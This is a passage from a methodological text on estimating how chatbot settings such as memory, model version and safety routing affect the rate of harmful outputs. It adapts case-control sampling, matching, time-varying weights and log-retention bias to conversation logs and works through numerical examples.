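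*Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* (Kerr, Greenland and colleagues, 2023) explains that an odds ratio from risk-set sampling estimates a rate ratio only if the hazard ratio is constant and, when the analysis does not control for time, the share of people exposed is constant too. Kerr, Greenland and colleagues wrote the article after some of them had believed, during the review of a paper on COVID-19 vaccination, that risk-set sampling was enough.

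Kerr and colleagues calculate how much time matching matters in three-week examples where unexposed people gradually become exposed. With a constant hazard ratio of 2.5 and a burst of new exposure in the second week, the time-matched odds ratio is 2.50 and the unmatched one is 2.31. If the hazard ratio rises from 1.25 to 2.5 to 5 over the three weeks, the overall rate ratio is 3.34, the matched odds ratio is 3.02 and the unmatched one is 2.61. When the hazard ratio changes over time, they describe the matched odds ratio as a weighted mean of the hazard ratios that usually has no simple interpretation. For a chatbot whose memory affects the risk of harm more as a conversation goes on, separate ratios for early and late turns would be more informative.

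### Longer conversations with equally dangerous replies

The 2 million personal conversations in the memory log show how much the results of the two sampling schemes can differ. Suppose the hazard is 2 per 100,000 at every turn, with or without memory, but conversations last 20 turns with memory and 10 without.

| | Memory on | Memory off | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,200,000 | 800,000 | |
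| Turns at risk | 24,000,000 | 8,000,000 | |
| Cases | 480 | 160 | |
| Risk per 100,000 conversations | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Hazard per 100,000 turns | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Case-base controls are drawn in proportion to the 1.2 million conversations with memory and 0.8 million without, so the odds ratio is (480/160) / 1.5 = 2. (The exact risk ratio is 1.9998, because a conversation leaves the risk set after its first harm.) Risk-set sampling compares the 240 cases with memory and 160 without in the first ten turns to controls that again split 1.5 to 1, so the ratio is 1. The other 240 cases add nothing to the comparison because they occur at turns 11 to 20, where every available control also has memory on. We therefore cannot tell from the log whether memory would make a reply at turn 15 more dangerous, since no conversation without memory lasted that long.

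The ratio of 2 is useful to a company that wants to know how many harmful conversations it would avoid by switching memory off, and the ratio of 1 to an engineer who wants to know whether memory makes the model's next reply worse. Since memory doesn't make the next reply worse here, retraining the model to handle stored notes better would prevent no harms. Ending every conversation after ten turns would prevent 240, as many as switching memory off.

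If users responded to either remedy by opening a second conversation and continuing, the ratio per conversation would improve, but each user would still see 20 turns and face the same risk. The ratio of 2 is causal only if memory makes the conversations longer. If people with more to discuss tend to switch memory on, their intended conversation length is a confounder, and the investigator has to adjust for it.

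Genetic studies offer a close parallel, with death corresponding to the end of a conversation. In *The importance of distinguishing between the odds ratio and the incidence rate*, Waltoft, Pedersen and colleagues (2015) simulated the lives of 10,000 people with gene variants that could affect both a disease and length of life. Drawing controls at the age when each case fell ill recovered the true rate ratio in every scenario, but drawing them from everyone who had not fallen ill by age 90 often did not. With the second method, a variant that raised the rate of disease by 10% appeared protective in some scenarios where it also raised the death rate, because many carriers died before they could fall ill. Even when the disease was rare, the discrepancy remained unless the variant had no effect on length of life.

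### Exposures that change midway

The exposure at the first message of a conversation may differ from the exposure when the harm occurs. For example, a user may switch models at the eighth message, the context grows with every turn, and a safety system may route the conversation to a more cautious model after the user shows signs of distress.

Risk-set sampling partly deals with this, because it compares exposures at the same turn. A conversation that will switch models at turn 20 still counts as unswitched in a comparison at turn 14, which avoids the immortal time described earlier. But the current exposure may not be enough, because the sampled analysis needs complete histories whenever the full cohort analysis would. Penning de Vries and Groenwold observe that researchers who use risk-set sampling often look only at exposure and confounders at or just before the event.

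The difficulty is greatest when the system reacts to the user. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training that makes ChatGPT respond more carefully when earlier messages show distress or harmful intent. A separate model writes short safety summaries that carry this context into later conversations for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, these changes improved the rate of safe responses by 50%. In a log, however, safety summaries would appear mostly where the danger was already high, so conversations with a summary could easily contain more harm than those without, even if the summaries prevented many harms.

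Adjusting for distress creates a new problem if the exposure also affects distress. Suppose a coin toss assigns each of 2 million conversations to a careful model or an ordinary one. By the midpoint, 10% of users with the careful model are distressed, compared with 30% of those with the ordinary model. For the second half, a router gives the careful model to 80% of distressed users and 20% of the others.

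For simplicity, all harms occur in the second half. The risk for distressed users is then 100 per 100,000 with the ordinary model and 50 with the careful one. For other users, it is 10 and 5. The table shows the conversations that kept the same model throughout:

| Model throughout | Distressed at midpoint | Conversations | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Yes | 80,000 | 40 | 2.5 | 100 |
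| Careful | No | 180,000 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 60,000 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Ordinary | No | 560,000 | 56 | 2.5 | 140 |

Without any adjustment, the risks are 18.8 per 100,000 with the careful model and 18.7 with the ordinary one, a ratio of 1.01. The careful model looks ineffective because the router sends it the most dangerous conversations. Adjusting for distress gives a ratio of 0.5, since the careful model halves the risk both among distressed users and among the rest. This ratio is still too high because it compares users who were equally distressed at the midpoint, which leaves out the harm the careful model prevented by keeping many people from becoming distressed.

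The true ratio compares the risk if all 2 million conversations had used the careful model throughout with the risk if they had all used the ordinary model throughout. The risk with the careful model would be 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 per 100,000. The risk with the ordinary model would be 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37 per 100,000, so the ratio is 9.5 / 37 ≈ 0.26.

The problem can be worse in real data, because vulnerable users may be more likely both to become distressed and to receive a harmful reply. Users who become distressed despite the careful model are then an unusually vulnerable group, so comparing them with distressed users of the ordinary model makes the careful model look worse than it is. *Estimating the causal effect of a time-varying treatment on time-to-event* (Lok, Gill and colleagues, 2003) describes the general problem in medicine. When doctors adapt treatment to a patient's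 condition, earlier treatment may have affected that condition, so comparing patients in the same condition does not isolate the effect of treatment.

The 0.5 does describe a narrower effect, that of the router's choice at the midpoint on the rest of the conversation. *Leukotriene-modifying agent chemoprophylaxis for severe influenza illness* uses both approaches to study whether an asthma drug prevents severe influenza. It compares everyone taking the drug throughout with nobody taking it, and separately analyzes only the stretches of follow-up in which the confounders cannot lie on the path from drug to outcome.

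### Weights that follow the conversation

The weights in the table recover 0.26 by using a separate factor for each of the two assignments. The coin toss had a probability of 0.5, which gives a factor of 2. A distressed user had an 80% chance of getting the careful model in the second half, which gives a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the weight is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. A user who was not distressed had a 20% chance, which gives a factor of 1/0.2 = 5, so the weight is 2 × 5 = 10.

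After weighting, there are 190 cases with the careful model and 740 with the ordinary one. Each model has 2 million weighted conversations, so controls drawn in the second half would balance and the ratio is 190/740 = 0.26. Distress affects the weights, but the final comparison does not hold it fixed, so the result still includes the benefit of preventing distress.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold extend this to any number of turns in their theorem for sustained exposure. If Aⱼ is the exposure at turn j, the weight at turn k is

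Wₖ = Π 1 / Pr[Aⱼ = aⱼ | history up to turn j, no harm yet, Sⱼ=1],

where the product runs from j = 0 to k. "History" covers earlier exposures and all measured confounders up to that turn. The investigator then proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate the probabilities from the controls, including how often conversations switch exposure.
2. Drop each conversation from the turn at which it switches.
3. Give each remaining case its weight at the turn when the harm occurred.
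4. Give each control the sum of its weights at the turns when it was drawn.
5. Divide the weighted exposure odds among cases by those among controls.

The result is the hazard ratio for always having the exposure compared with never having it. Exchangeability now has to hold at every turn. Among conversations with the same history and no harm yet, the next exposure must be unrelated to how the conversation would later have gone if it were always exposed or never exposed. The chance of being selected as a control must also not depend on the history, and the theorem again assumes constant sampling and constant hazards.

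Some exposures cannot be compared as "always" versus "never". For example, a conversation cannot have a long context throughout unless the user starts by pasting in a large document. The investigator could instead compare a context limit, such as the 20,000 tokens suggested earlier, with no limit. Weights also cannot help if a router sends every distressed user to the careful model, because positivity then fails: there are no distressed users on the other models to compare with.

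Long conversations can produce very large weights even when every choice remains possible. If a coin toss sets the initial model and each later turn has a 90% chance of keeping it, a conversation that never switches has a weight of about 15 by turn 20 and about 350 by turn 50. A few such conversations could dominate the estimate. *Estimation of time-varying treatment effects using marginal structural models* (2024) proposes weights for statistical models in which only recent treatment matters, and a test to choose how far back to go. For a chatbot, this might mean studying which model wrote the last five replies, provided that earlier replies have no lasting effect on the risk.

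Estimating these probabilities from a case-control sample is also awkward because cases are far more common in the sample than in the log, and controls come only from the moments when harms occurred. *Estimation of the causal effects of time-varying treatments in nested case-control studies* (2024) addresses this by first weighting the sampled units to represent the full population. Mésidor, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Use of causal inference methods in case–control studies*, call this approach promising but find large gaps in the methods available for risk-set sampling. Only three of the 23 applications they reviewed from ten years of medical literature dealt with confounders that change over time.

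A company usually logs which model wrote every reply, so it can count switches between models in the full log instead of estimating them from sampled controls. But if the switches depend on distress, and only a careful reader can recognise distress, the investigator still needs the sample.

### Users who leave and safeguards that end conversations

The theorems assume that every conversation continues until a harm occurs or the study ends. In practice, users leave early and some safeguards close conversations. The investigator can treat an early ending as part of the effect or as *censoring*, which means follow-up stopped before anyone could see whether a harm would have occurred.

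The simpler approach is to treat endings as part of the effect, so that a conversation that closes at turn 6 without harm counts as harmless. The risk ratio then measures a change's effect on conversations as people actually have them, including any effect on when they leave. If the investigator instead treats endings as censoring, the risk ratio estimates what the effect would have been if every conversation had continued, which is closer to the effect on the model's replies. The investigator must then assume that, among conversations with the same recorded history, those that ended would have gone on to produce harm as often as those that continued.

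Comparing conversations at the same turn can still give a biased estimate of memory's effect. Suppose memory has no effect on any reply, and half of all users are distressed. The hazard is 10 per 100,000 turns for distressed users and 2 for the rest. With memory on, 80% of each group reaches turn 14. With memory off, 80% of distressed users reach it, but only 20% of the others do. At turn 14, the average hazard is 6 with memory and 8.4 without it, a ratio of 0.71. Memory seems to make replies safer because it keeps more low-risk users talking until turn 14.

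Randomly assigning memory at the start would not prevent this distortion, because it arises later, from which users leave. Weighting each conversation by one over its chance of reaching turn 14 removes it. The weights are 1/0.8 for most groups and 1/0.2 for low-risk users without memory. They restore an even mix of users, and the ratio returns to 1. An investigator needs to measure distress to calculate these weights.

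Deployed safeguards make the assumption harder to defend because they end conversations that look dangerous, so when a conversation stops depends on what it contains. Davidov and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by deciding how many attempts to make on each prompt before they see any response.

Suppose an old and a new version each handle a million conversations, and their models are equally dangerous. The old version produces 400 harms. The new version has a safeguard that closes 10,000 conversations in their first few turns, including 200 that would have become harmful, so it produces 200 harms. The risk ratio of 0.5 correctly describes the new version and its safeguard together.

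If the investigator treats the closed conversations as censored and leaves them out, the ratio is (200/990,000) / (400/1,000,000), or about 0.51. This estimate would be seriously wrong in a study of the model itself, whose true ratio is 1. Weighting can correct the error only if some conversations with the same warning signs continued. If the safeguard closes all of them, the company would need to replay the openings of those conversations in a test environment and see what the model writes next.

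Whether to count a safeguard's effect depends on what the company plans to change. It needs the 0.5 if it is deciding whether to release the new version with the safeguard, and the 1 if it wants to put the same model into a product without the safeguard.

### When to prefer each scheme

| What the study needs | Better scheme | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a starting setting on whole conversations | Case-base | Includes effects through length and does not assume constant hazards |
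| Danger of a reply at a given point | Risk-set | Compares conversations that got equally far |
| Effect of an exposure that changes midway | Usually risk-set | Uses exposure up to the moment of harm |
| Controls for several harms | Case-base | The sample does not depend on when one particular harm occurred |
| Absolute risks | Case-base | Each control represents a known number of conversations |
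| Causes of harm late in long conversations | Risk-set | Every case gets controls that lasted as long |

The last row alone can be reason enough to choose risk-set sampling. If only 1% of conversations reach turn 40, a case-base sample of 8,320 controls contains about 83 that do, and all the harms after that point have to be compared with controls from that same small group. Risk-set sampling draws ten controls for each of those harms. It can also reduce the work per control, because a reader checking what had happened by turn 14 can stop there. If an investigator has to rerun conversations to measure an internal feature of the model, stopping early also saves computing time.

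A random sample from the whole base can still support an analysis over time if it includes complete histories. *Marginal Structural Cox Models with Case-Cohort Sampling*, by Lee, Hudgens and colleagues, uses such a sample with time-varying weights to estimate the effects of changing exposures. Confounder histories are collected only for the cases and a random subset of the cohort. An investigator who expects to study both conversations and replies could start with this kind of sample, then add risk-set controls for the late turns it covers poorly. The added controls need weights based on their own chance of selection, so the investigator has to record how many conversations were eligible at each draw.

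## Matching controls to cases

So far, the investigator has drawn controls at random, either from the whole log or from the conversations that had reached the same turn. A *matched* design restricts the draw to conversations that resemble the case on chosen variables. For example, if a case is about a personal topic, the investigator draws its control at random from the conversations about personal topics. Matching is common in medicine, and most of the 23 applications that Mésidor and colleagues reviewed used it.

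Matching is a way to remove confounding in a cohort study, because the researcher matches unexposed units to exposed ones. In the memory log, a set of memory-off conversations with the same mix of topics as the memory-on ones would have half their risk, so a plain comparison would give the true ratio of 2. A case-control study matches controls to cases instead, so its exposed and unexposed conversations still differ in topic. For this reason, according to *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020), the crude odds ratio from a matched case-control sample has no causal interpretation, and only the odds ratios within levels of the matched variable do.

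With one control per case, matched on topic, the expected sample looks like this:

| Topic | Memory | Cases | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | On | 480 | 384 |
| Personal | Off | 160 | 256 |
| Other | On | 64 | 38.4 |
| Other | Off | 128 | 153.6 |
| All | On | 544 | 422.4 |
| All | Off | 288 | 409.6 |

Within personal conversations, the odds ratio is (480/160) / (384/256) = 2, and it is also 2 within other conversations. An investigator who ignores topic gets (544/288) / (422.4/409.6) = 1.83.

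Random controls gave a crude ratio of 4.86, so matching turned a large overestimate into a small underestimate. Matching made 77% of the controls personal, like the cases. Personal conversations usually have memory on, so the share of controls with memory on rose from 28% to 51%. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020), in *Causal Diagrams*, distinguish the original confounding, which remains in such a sample, from the selection bias added by choosing controls by topic. Mansournia and Poole (2023), in *Case–control matching on confounders revisited*, find that this mixture nearly always arises when the matched variable is a confounder.

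Ignoring the matching usually gives a crude ratio too close to 1, according to the explanatory paper for the reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*. If memory had no effect, cases and matched controls would have memory turned on equally often within each topic, and the crude ratio would be exactly 1. Ignoring the matching therefore tends to hide real effects more than it produces false ones, at least when there are no other confounders.

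Matching can also create a bias where none existed, as Pearce (2016) points out in *Analysis of matched case-control studies*. Suppose 2 million conversations come from paying users, with memory on in 60%, and 8 million from free users, with memory on in 20%. The risk of a harmful output is 10 per 100,000 conversations with memory on and 5 per 100,000 with it off, on either plan. The plan is therefore not a confounder, and random controls give the correct ratio of 2 without adjustment. Controls matched on plan give a crude ratio of 1.81, so the investigator has to adjust for plan.

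### What matching buys

Matching in a case-control study is meant to make estimates more precise. *Analysis of matched case-control studies* gives the example of lung cancer, where randomly chosen controls would be much younger than the patients. Adjusting for age would then leave mostly controls in the younger group and mostly cases in the older group, so neither group would allow a good comparison. Matching on age makes the numbers of cases and controls more even within each age group.

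In the memory log, a random sample of 832 controls would include only 166 personal conversations to compare with 640 personal cases. If we compare within topics and assume one common ratio, this sample has 37% of the efficiency of the full log. Matching on topic raises that to 52%. With ten controls per case, matching raises efficiency less, from 82% to 91%. *A simulation study on matched case-control designs* found no distinct gain in precision from matching in its basic scenario. Matching there removed much of the bias, and adjusting for the matched variable removed nearly all the rest.

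The gain also disappears if someone has to read conversations to learn their topics. One conversation in five is personal, so an investigator who wants 640 personal controls has to read about 3,200 conversations and discard most of them. Keeping all 3,200 as random controls would give 65% efficiency instead of 52% for the same amount of reading.

### Counting the pairs

With one control per case, the analysis can be very simple. The expected pairs in the memory log are:

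| | Control had memory on | Control had memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Case had memory on | 300.8 | 243.2 |
| Case had memory off | 121.6 | 166.4 |

The ratio of the two kinds of *discordant* pair, in which only one member had memory on, is 243.2/121.6 = 2. Penning de Vries and Groenwold prove that this ratio equals the causal risk ratio when the control is chosen at random from all units with the same confounders as the case. The proof assumes consistency, exchangeability, positivity, and a risk ratio that is the same at every level of the confounders.

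To see why it works, take one level with N conversations, of which a share p have memory on. Let R₁ be the risk with memory and R₀ the risk without. The level has N × p × R₁ exposed cases, and each has a chance 1 − p of drawing an unexposed control. It has N × (1 − p) × R₀ unexposed cases, and each has a chance p of drawing an exposed control. Adding up the levels gives

pairs with only the case exposed / pairs with only the control exposed = Σ N p (1 − p) R₁ / Σ N p (1 − p) R₀.

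If R₁ is always θ times R₀, the right side is θ.

The same count works for risk-set sampling, where each control comes from conversations that share the case's confounders and were still running without harm at the same turn. The pairs then give the hazard ratio, provided it is constant across turns and confounder levels. For an exposure sustained over many turns, the control must match the case's whole confounder history and must also have kept one exposure setting throughout. Penning de Vries and Groenwold's theorem for this design does not assume exchangeability, but its ratio compares conversations that always had the exposure with others that never did. To interpret that ratio as a causal effect, an investigator must still assume that harm would otherwise have occurred at the same rate in both groups.

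### Conditional logistic regression

Counting pairs is not enough when cases have several controls each or when the investigator also needs to adjust for variables outside the match, such as language. The usual method is then *conditional logistic regression*. It takes each matched set and calculates, given that exactly one member became a case, the probability that it was the one that actually did. For a case numbered 0 and controls numbered 1 to M, this is

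exp(βA₀ + γX₀) / Σ exp(βAᵢ + γXᵢ),

where the sum runs from i = 0 to M, A is the exposure, X is the unmatched variable, and exp(β) is the odds ratio for the exposure. The regression chooses the β and γ that make the observed cases most probable.

With one control per case and no X, the exposed member of a discordant pair is the case with probability exp(β) / (1 + exp(β)). In the memory log, the exposed member was the case in 243.2 of 364.8 discordant pairs, or two thirds, so exp(β) is 2. The other 56% of pairs have the same setting on both sides. They contribute nothing to the estimate because their probability is one half whatever β is. *A review of spatial causal inference methods for environmental and epidemiological applications* (2020) lists discarding data in this way among the drawbacks of matched analysis.

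Ordinary logistic regression with a separate term for every pair would also get no information from those pairs, and it would estimate an odds ratio of 4 instead of 2 because each term covers only two conversations. If the match is on a broad category such as topic, the investigator can ignore the individual pairs and adjust for the category itself, which is slightly more efficient (52% against 50% for the pairs). The analysis has to keep the individual pairs when they were matched on something like the user or a near-identical prompt.

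Penning de Vries and Groenwold prove that conditional logistic regression recovers the odds ratio among units with the same confounder values, even if the investigator matched on only some of the confounders, as long as the model adjusts correctly for the rest. Their proof covers controls drawn from conversations that ended without harm, which are almost all conversations when the rate is 8 harms per 100,000.

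Neither regression can estimate how much the matched variable itself affects the harm. In conditional logistic regression, every conversation in a matched set has the same value for that variable, so its term cancels. Ordinary regression gives a meaningless figure. In the matched memory sample, it gives personal topics an odds ratio of 0.75, although they are ten times as risky as the others. To recover the real effect, the investigator needs to know how many conversations each control represents. The investigator can still test whether memory's effect *differs* between topics by estimating a separate ratio for each.

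### When the effect differs between levels

Suppose memory triples the risk in personal conversations, from 20 to 60 per 100,000, and leaves it at 2 per 100,000 in other conversations. The risk across the whole log would be 13.6 per 100,000 with memory on in every conversation and 5.6 with it off in every conversation, so the true ratio is 2.43. The estimate from the pairs is (288 + 25.6) / (96 + 25.6) = 2.58.

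The gap arises because each level counts in proportion to p(1 − p) in the formula above, which is largest where the exposure is evenly split and discordant pairs are most common. The distortion can be much larger. If memory were on in 98% of personal conversations, nearly all their pairs would be concordant and the ratio would fall to 1.47, while the true ratio would still be 2.43.

The simplest remedy is to report the ratios of 3 and 1 separately. The investigator can also recover the overall ratio of 2.43, because controls matched on topic still show how common memory is within each topic, which is all the weights from case-base sampling require.

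### Overmatching

*Overmatching* means matching on a variable that makes the study worse. In the milder form, the variable is closely tied to the exposure but has little effect on the harm. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on childhood diarrhoea in western Kenya, explains that nearly everyone in a matched set may then have the same exposure, which defeats the purpose of matching. For example, if memory is always on in one of a company's apps and always off in the other, matching on app would produce no discordant pairs.

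Matching on the user is a less obvious example, because it usefully holds constant everything stable about a person, including unmeasured traits such as loneliness. *Thrombosis after Travel* discusses a study of blood clots that used patients' partners as controls for a similar reason, since partners share much of a lifestyle. But partners also tend to travel together, and travel was the exposure. The investigators used a matched analysis to deal with the resulting bias.

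However, a matched analysis cannot restore the lost information. Most people rarely change their memory setting. If only 5% of the 832 cases came from users who had memory on half the time, and everyone else never switched, about 21 pairs would be discordant. The 95% interval around the ratio of 2 would run from 0.8 to 5.0. The estimate would also apply only to people who switch, some of whom may have done so because of a bad conversation. Matching on the user works much better for an exposure that changes often for reasons unrelated to the user, such as which model a router picks for each query.

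The more serious form of overmatching is matching on something the exposure changes. Suppose personal conversations last either 10 or 20 turns, and each turn carries the same hazard of 2 per 100,000. Memory raises the share of long conversations from 20% to 60%. The risk per conversation is then 32 per 100,000 with memory and 24 without, a ratio of 1.33. Matching on final length compares only conversations of the same length and gives a ratio of 1, which hides the harm memory causes by making conversations longer. Final length is also a poor matching variable because a harmful reply may itself end or prolong the conversation.

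Matching on refusal history can produce an effect out of nothing. Imagine that a coin toss assigns 2 million conversations to an old or a new model version, and that half the users have hostile aims. The risk of a later harm is 50 per 100,000 for hostile users and 5 for the rest, whichever version answers, so the true ratio is 1. The versions differ only in how they treat the opening request:

| | Old version | New version |
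|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests refused | 90% | 50% |
| Other requests refused | 30% | 2% |
| Later risk after a refusal, per 100,000 | 38.8 | 48.3 |
| Later risk after no refusal, per 100,000 | 10.6 | 20.2 |

The new version looks worse in both rows. It refuses so few innocent requests that almost everyone it refuses is hostile. It also lets through more hostile users, so they make up a larger share of the unrefused group. Pairs matched on refusal give a ratio of 1.43.

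Sentiment has the same problem if the investigator measures it after the exposure has begun. In the earlier example of the careful and ordinary models, matching on distress at the midpoint would give 0.5 instead of the true 0.26, just as adjusting for it did. Scoring sentiment over a whole transcript is even worse, because the score then includes the user's reaction to the harmful reply.

An analyst can undo a regression adjustment by rerunning the regression without the variable, but leaving a matched variable out of the analysis does not undo the match, because the controls are still an unrepresentative sample. Correcting for this requires knowing each control's probability of selection, which investigators who match by hand often fail to record.

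### Matching on the text of a prompt

The label "personal" covers both a question about a birthday gift and a fear of being poisoned. An investigator could match cases and controls more closely by comparing *embeddings* of the users' opening messages. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

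There is no natural cutoff for how similar a control must be to its case. A loose cutoff lets confounding back in. If one in five controls for the personal cases were about something else, the pair ratio in the memory log would rise from 2 to 2.59. A stricter cutoff reduces this confounding but leaves some cases without controls. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) pairs near-identical prompts to study how users react to refusals, and obtains 61 pairs from one model's 537 refusals. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) treats match quality as something to test by experiment. In the memory study, readers who cannot see the memory setting could judge whether the case and control in each of a sample of pairs share a purpose.

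Two prompts can also be close for the wrong reasons, such as both being in Portuguese or both asking for a poem. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, observe that adjustment needs only the aspects of a text that predict both the exposure and the outcome, and they train embeddings to keep those. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, shows that if each text is a mixture of topics, controlling for an ordinary embedding is valid exactly when controlling for the mixture would be. Two messages about spying neighbours might have the same mixture even though one user is plotting a novel and the other is frightened.

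Many chatbot prompts are short, and in Freyaldenhoven's model the error in a text's embedding shrinks with the square root of the text's length. A ten-word prompt therefore has about ten times the error of a thousand-word one.

Another approach is to predict from the text the probability that memory is on, and match on that probability alone. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) warns that this gives biased estimates in general when the true confounder is hidden and the text gives only partial information about it.

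The text to embed should come from before the exposure could have an effect. Embedding the whole transcript would match on the model's replies, and embedding the stored notes would let conversations with memory match only one another. Memory may affect even the opening message. A user who expects the assistant to remember may write only "it happened again", while a user whose assistant has no memory explains the whole story. Messages with the same wording could then come from people in very different situations.

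Cases without a close match are dropped, and they are unlikely to be typical. Penning de Vries and Groenwold's theorem allows this if, among cases with the same confounders, the chance of being matched does not depend on the exposure. But the theorem also assumes a constant effect. In the earlier example log, memory triples the risk for personal topics and has no effect on others. If 90% of the cases on other topics are matched but only 30% of the personal ones, whose openings are longer and more individual, the pair ratio falls from 2.58 to 2.11. If the most dangerous conversations have openings unlike any others, a study matched on text will provide no information about them. The investigator should at least report how many cases went unmatched and what they were about.

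### When to match

An investigator should match on a variable only if it strongly affects the harm, was fixed before the exposure began, and is already logged for every conversation. Language and calendar week often qualify. Even then, matching is worthwhile mainly when random sampling would select too few controls from the groups where cases are concentrated. *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?* adds that matching is worthwhile only if the number of controls discarded for lack of a matching case is moderate.

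Other confounders are better adjusted for in the analysis. If extra controls take little work to add, drawing ten at random per case gives more precision than matching one, and the investigator can still change the list of confounders later or use the same controls to study another harm. The argument for matching is strongest when each control takes a lot of work, for instance when the exposure is an internal feature of the model.

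## When logs are incomplete

The designs so far let the investigator draw controls from every conversation that took place. Real logs have gaps because users delete chats, storage periods run out, and some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing. An incomplete log can still give the right ratio. Whether it does depends on the *retention probability*, the chance that a conversation's record is still in the log when the investigator does the study, and on how this probability varies with exposure and harm.

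### How losses change the ratio

Suppose N₁ conversations in the base have the exposure and N₀ do not, and they produce D₁ and D₀ cases. Let c₁ and c₀ be the retention probabilities of exposed and unexposed cases, and b₁ and b₀ those of exposed and unexposed conversations in the base. On average, the log still holds c₁D₁ exposed cases and c₀D₀ unexposed ones. Controls drawn at random from what remains of the base have exposure odds of b₁N₁ to b₀N₀. The odds ratio is therefore

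observed ratio = (c₁D₁ / c₀D₀) / (b₁N₁ / b₀N₀) = true ratio × (c₁/c₀) / (b₁/b₀),

where the true ratio, (D₁/D₀) / (N₁/N₀), is the one a complete log would give. The same formula holds within each level of a confounder. In the terms of Penning de Vries and Groenwold, the company's deletions add a second set of missing records to those that the investigator's sampling leaves out.

| Retention depends on | Exposed cases | Unexposed cases | Exposed base | Unexposed base | A true 2 appears as |
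|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure nor harm | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 2 |
| Exposure only | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% | 2 |
| Harm only | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Both, as a product | 90% | 60% | 45% | 30% | 2 |
| Both, not as a product | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% | 1.33 |

In the fourth row, ordinary conversations remain in the logs half as often as cases under either exposure, so the exposure's effect on retention cancels. In the last row, the exposure affects retention only in the base, so its effect does not cancel.

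The situation in the last row could easily arise in the memory log. People who switch memory off for privacy may also delete more of their chats, while the company keeps every conversation that its safety system flags. If the system flags every case, all 640 personal cases remain, along with 1,080,000 personal conversations with memory on and 480,000 with it off. The ratio is then (480/160) / (1,080,000/480,000) = 1.33. The ratio for other topics is also 1.33, so adjusting for topic does not help. If memory had no effect, the ratio would be 0.67, and memory would appear to protect users.

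Real safety systems miss some cases. If this one flags half of them, and the other half are kept only as often as ordinary conversations, the probabilities of keeping a case are 95% and 80%. The ratio is then 1.58, compared with 2 if the system flags no cases. Keeping more cases makes this estimate worse because cases are then no longer lost at the same rates as the base.

Losses that leave the ratio intact can still distort other results. Keeping every case but only half of the other conversations doubles both estimates of absolute risk. When memory's effect differs between topics, even loss that depends only on exposure can shift the overall ratio, because it changes the mix of topics. In the earlier example where memory triples the risk for personal topics only, keeping 90% of the conversations in one exposure group and 60% in the other would move the overall ratio from 2.43 to 2.49.

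Losing records at a rate that depends only on whether the output was harmful also biases the estimate more when harm is common and controls come from the whole base, which includes the cases. In Pearce's hypothetical cohort, keeping every case and half of the non-cases would lower the risk ratio from 2.00 to 1.77. The odds ratio from survivor sampling, which draws controls only from non-cases, would stay at 2.43.

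### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

The two companies publish their storage rules, and the rules differ by product and sometimes by model. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* covers its chatbot, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers Claude's consumer plans. These were the main rules in late 2026:

| Traffic | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
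| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| Claude, consumer plans | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 |
| OpenAI's API, by default | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if needed to prevent harm |
| OpenAI's API, zero data retention | Not stored | Usually not stored |
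| Claude Fable and Mythos models, for customers who otherwise have zero retention | 30 days | Longer |

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave consumer users of Claude the choice to let the company train on their chats. If they do, Anthropic may keep de-identified copies for up to five years.

Even a fixed 30-day limit, which seems unrelated to exposure or harm, can bias the estimate if flagged conversations are kept for longer, because the cases then come from a longer period than the controls. For example, a new model version might handle 10% of traffic in one month, 50% in the next and 90% in the third, and be exactly as dangerous as the old version. Half the cases would come from each version over the three months. If only the last month's ordinary conversations survive, the controls' exposure odds are 9 to 1 and the odds ratio is 1/9, or 0.11, so the new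 version appears to prevent nearly nine in ten harms. Discarding the cases from the first two months would remove the error.

For some customers, whether conversations are retained depends on the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that customers normally cannot combine zero data retention with the company's most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, but eligible customers can still have it with earlier models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* dates this rule to June 9, 2026 and explains it on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across many requests. If a bank has zero data retention for earlier models, the log might therefore contain 30 days of its conversations with Fable and none with an older Claude.

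This would be harmless if loss depended only on exposure, but the customers who insist on zero retention may also use the models for different work. Suppose they account for half of each model's traffic and have a risk of 2 harms per 100,000 conversations, compared with 10 for everyone else, whichever model answers. Because the log omits them only for the old model, the recorded risk is 6 for the new model and 10 for the old one, a ratio of 0.6 instead of the true 1. Comparing the models only among customers who allow storage for both gives the correct ratio. Anthropic is also temporarily letting eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for internal applications, so the newer models' logs have gaps too.

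Keeping flagged consumer chats for two years makes the loss of logs depend on harm alone if, under both exposures, the safety system flags harms equally well and users delete other chats equally often. Users can also make retention depend on the outcome. OpenAI stores temporary ChatGPT conversations for at most 30 days unless the user saves them, and users will often decide whether to save them after reading the replies.

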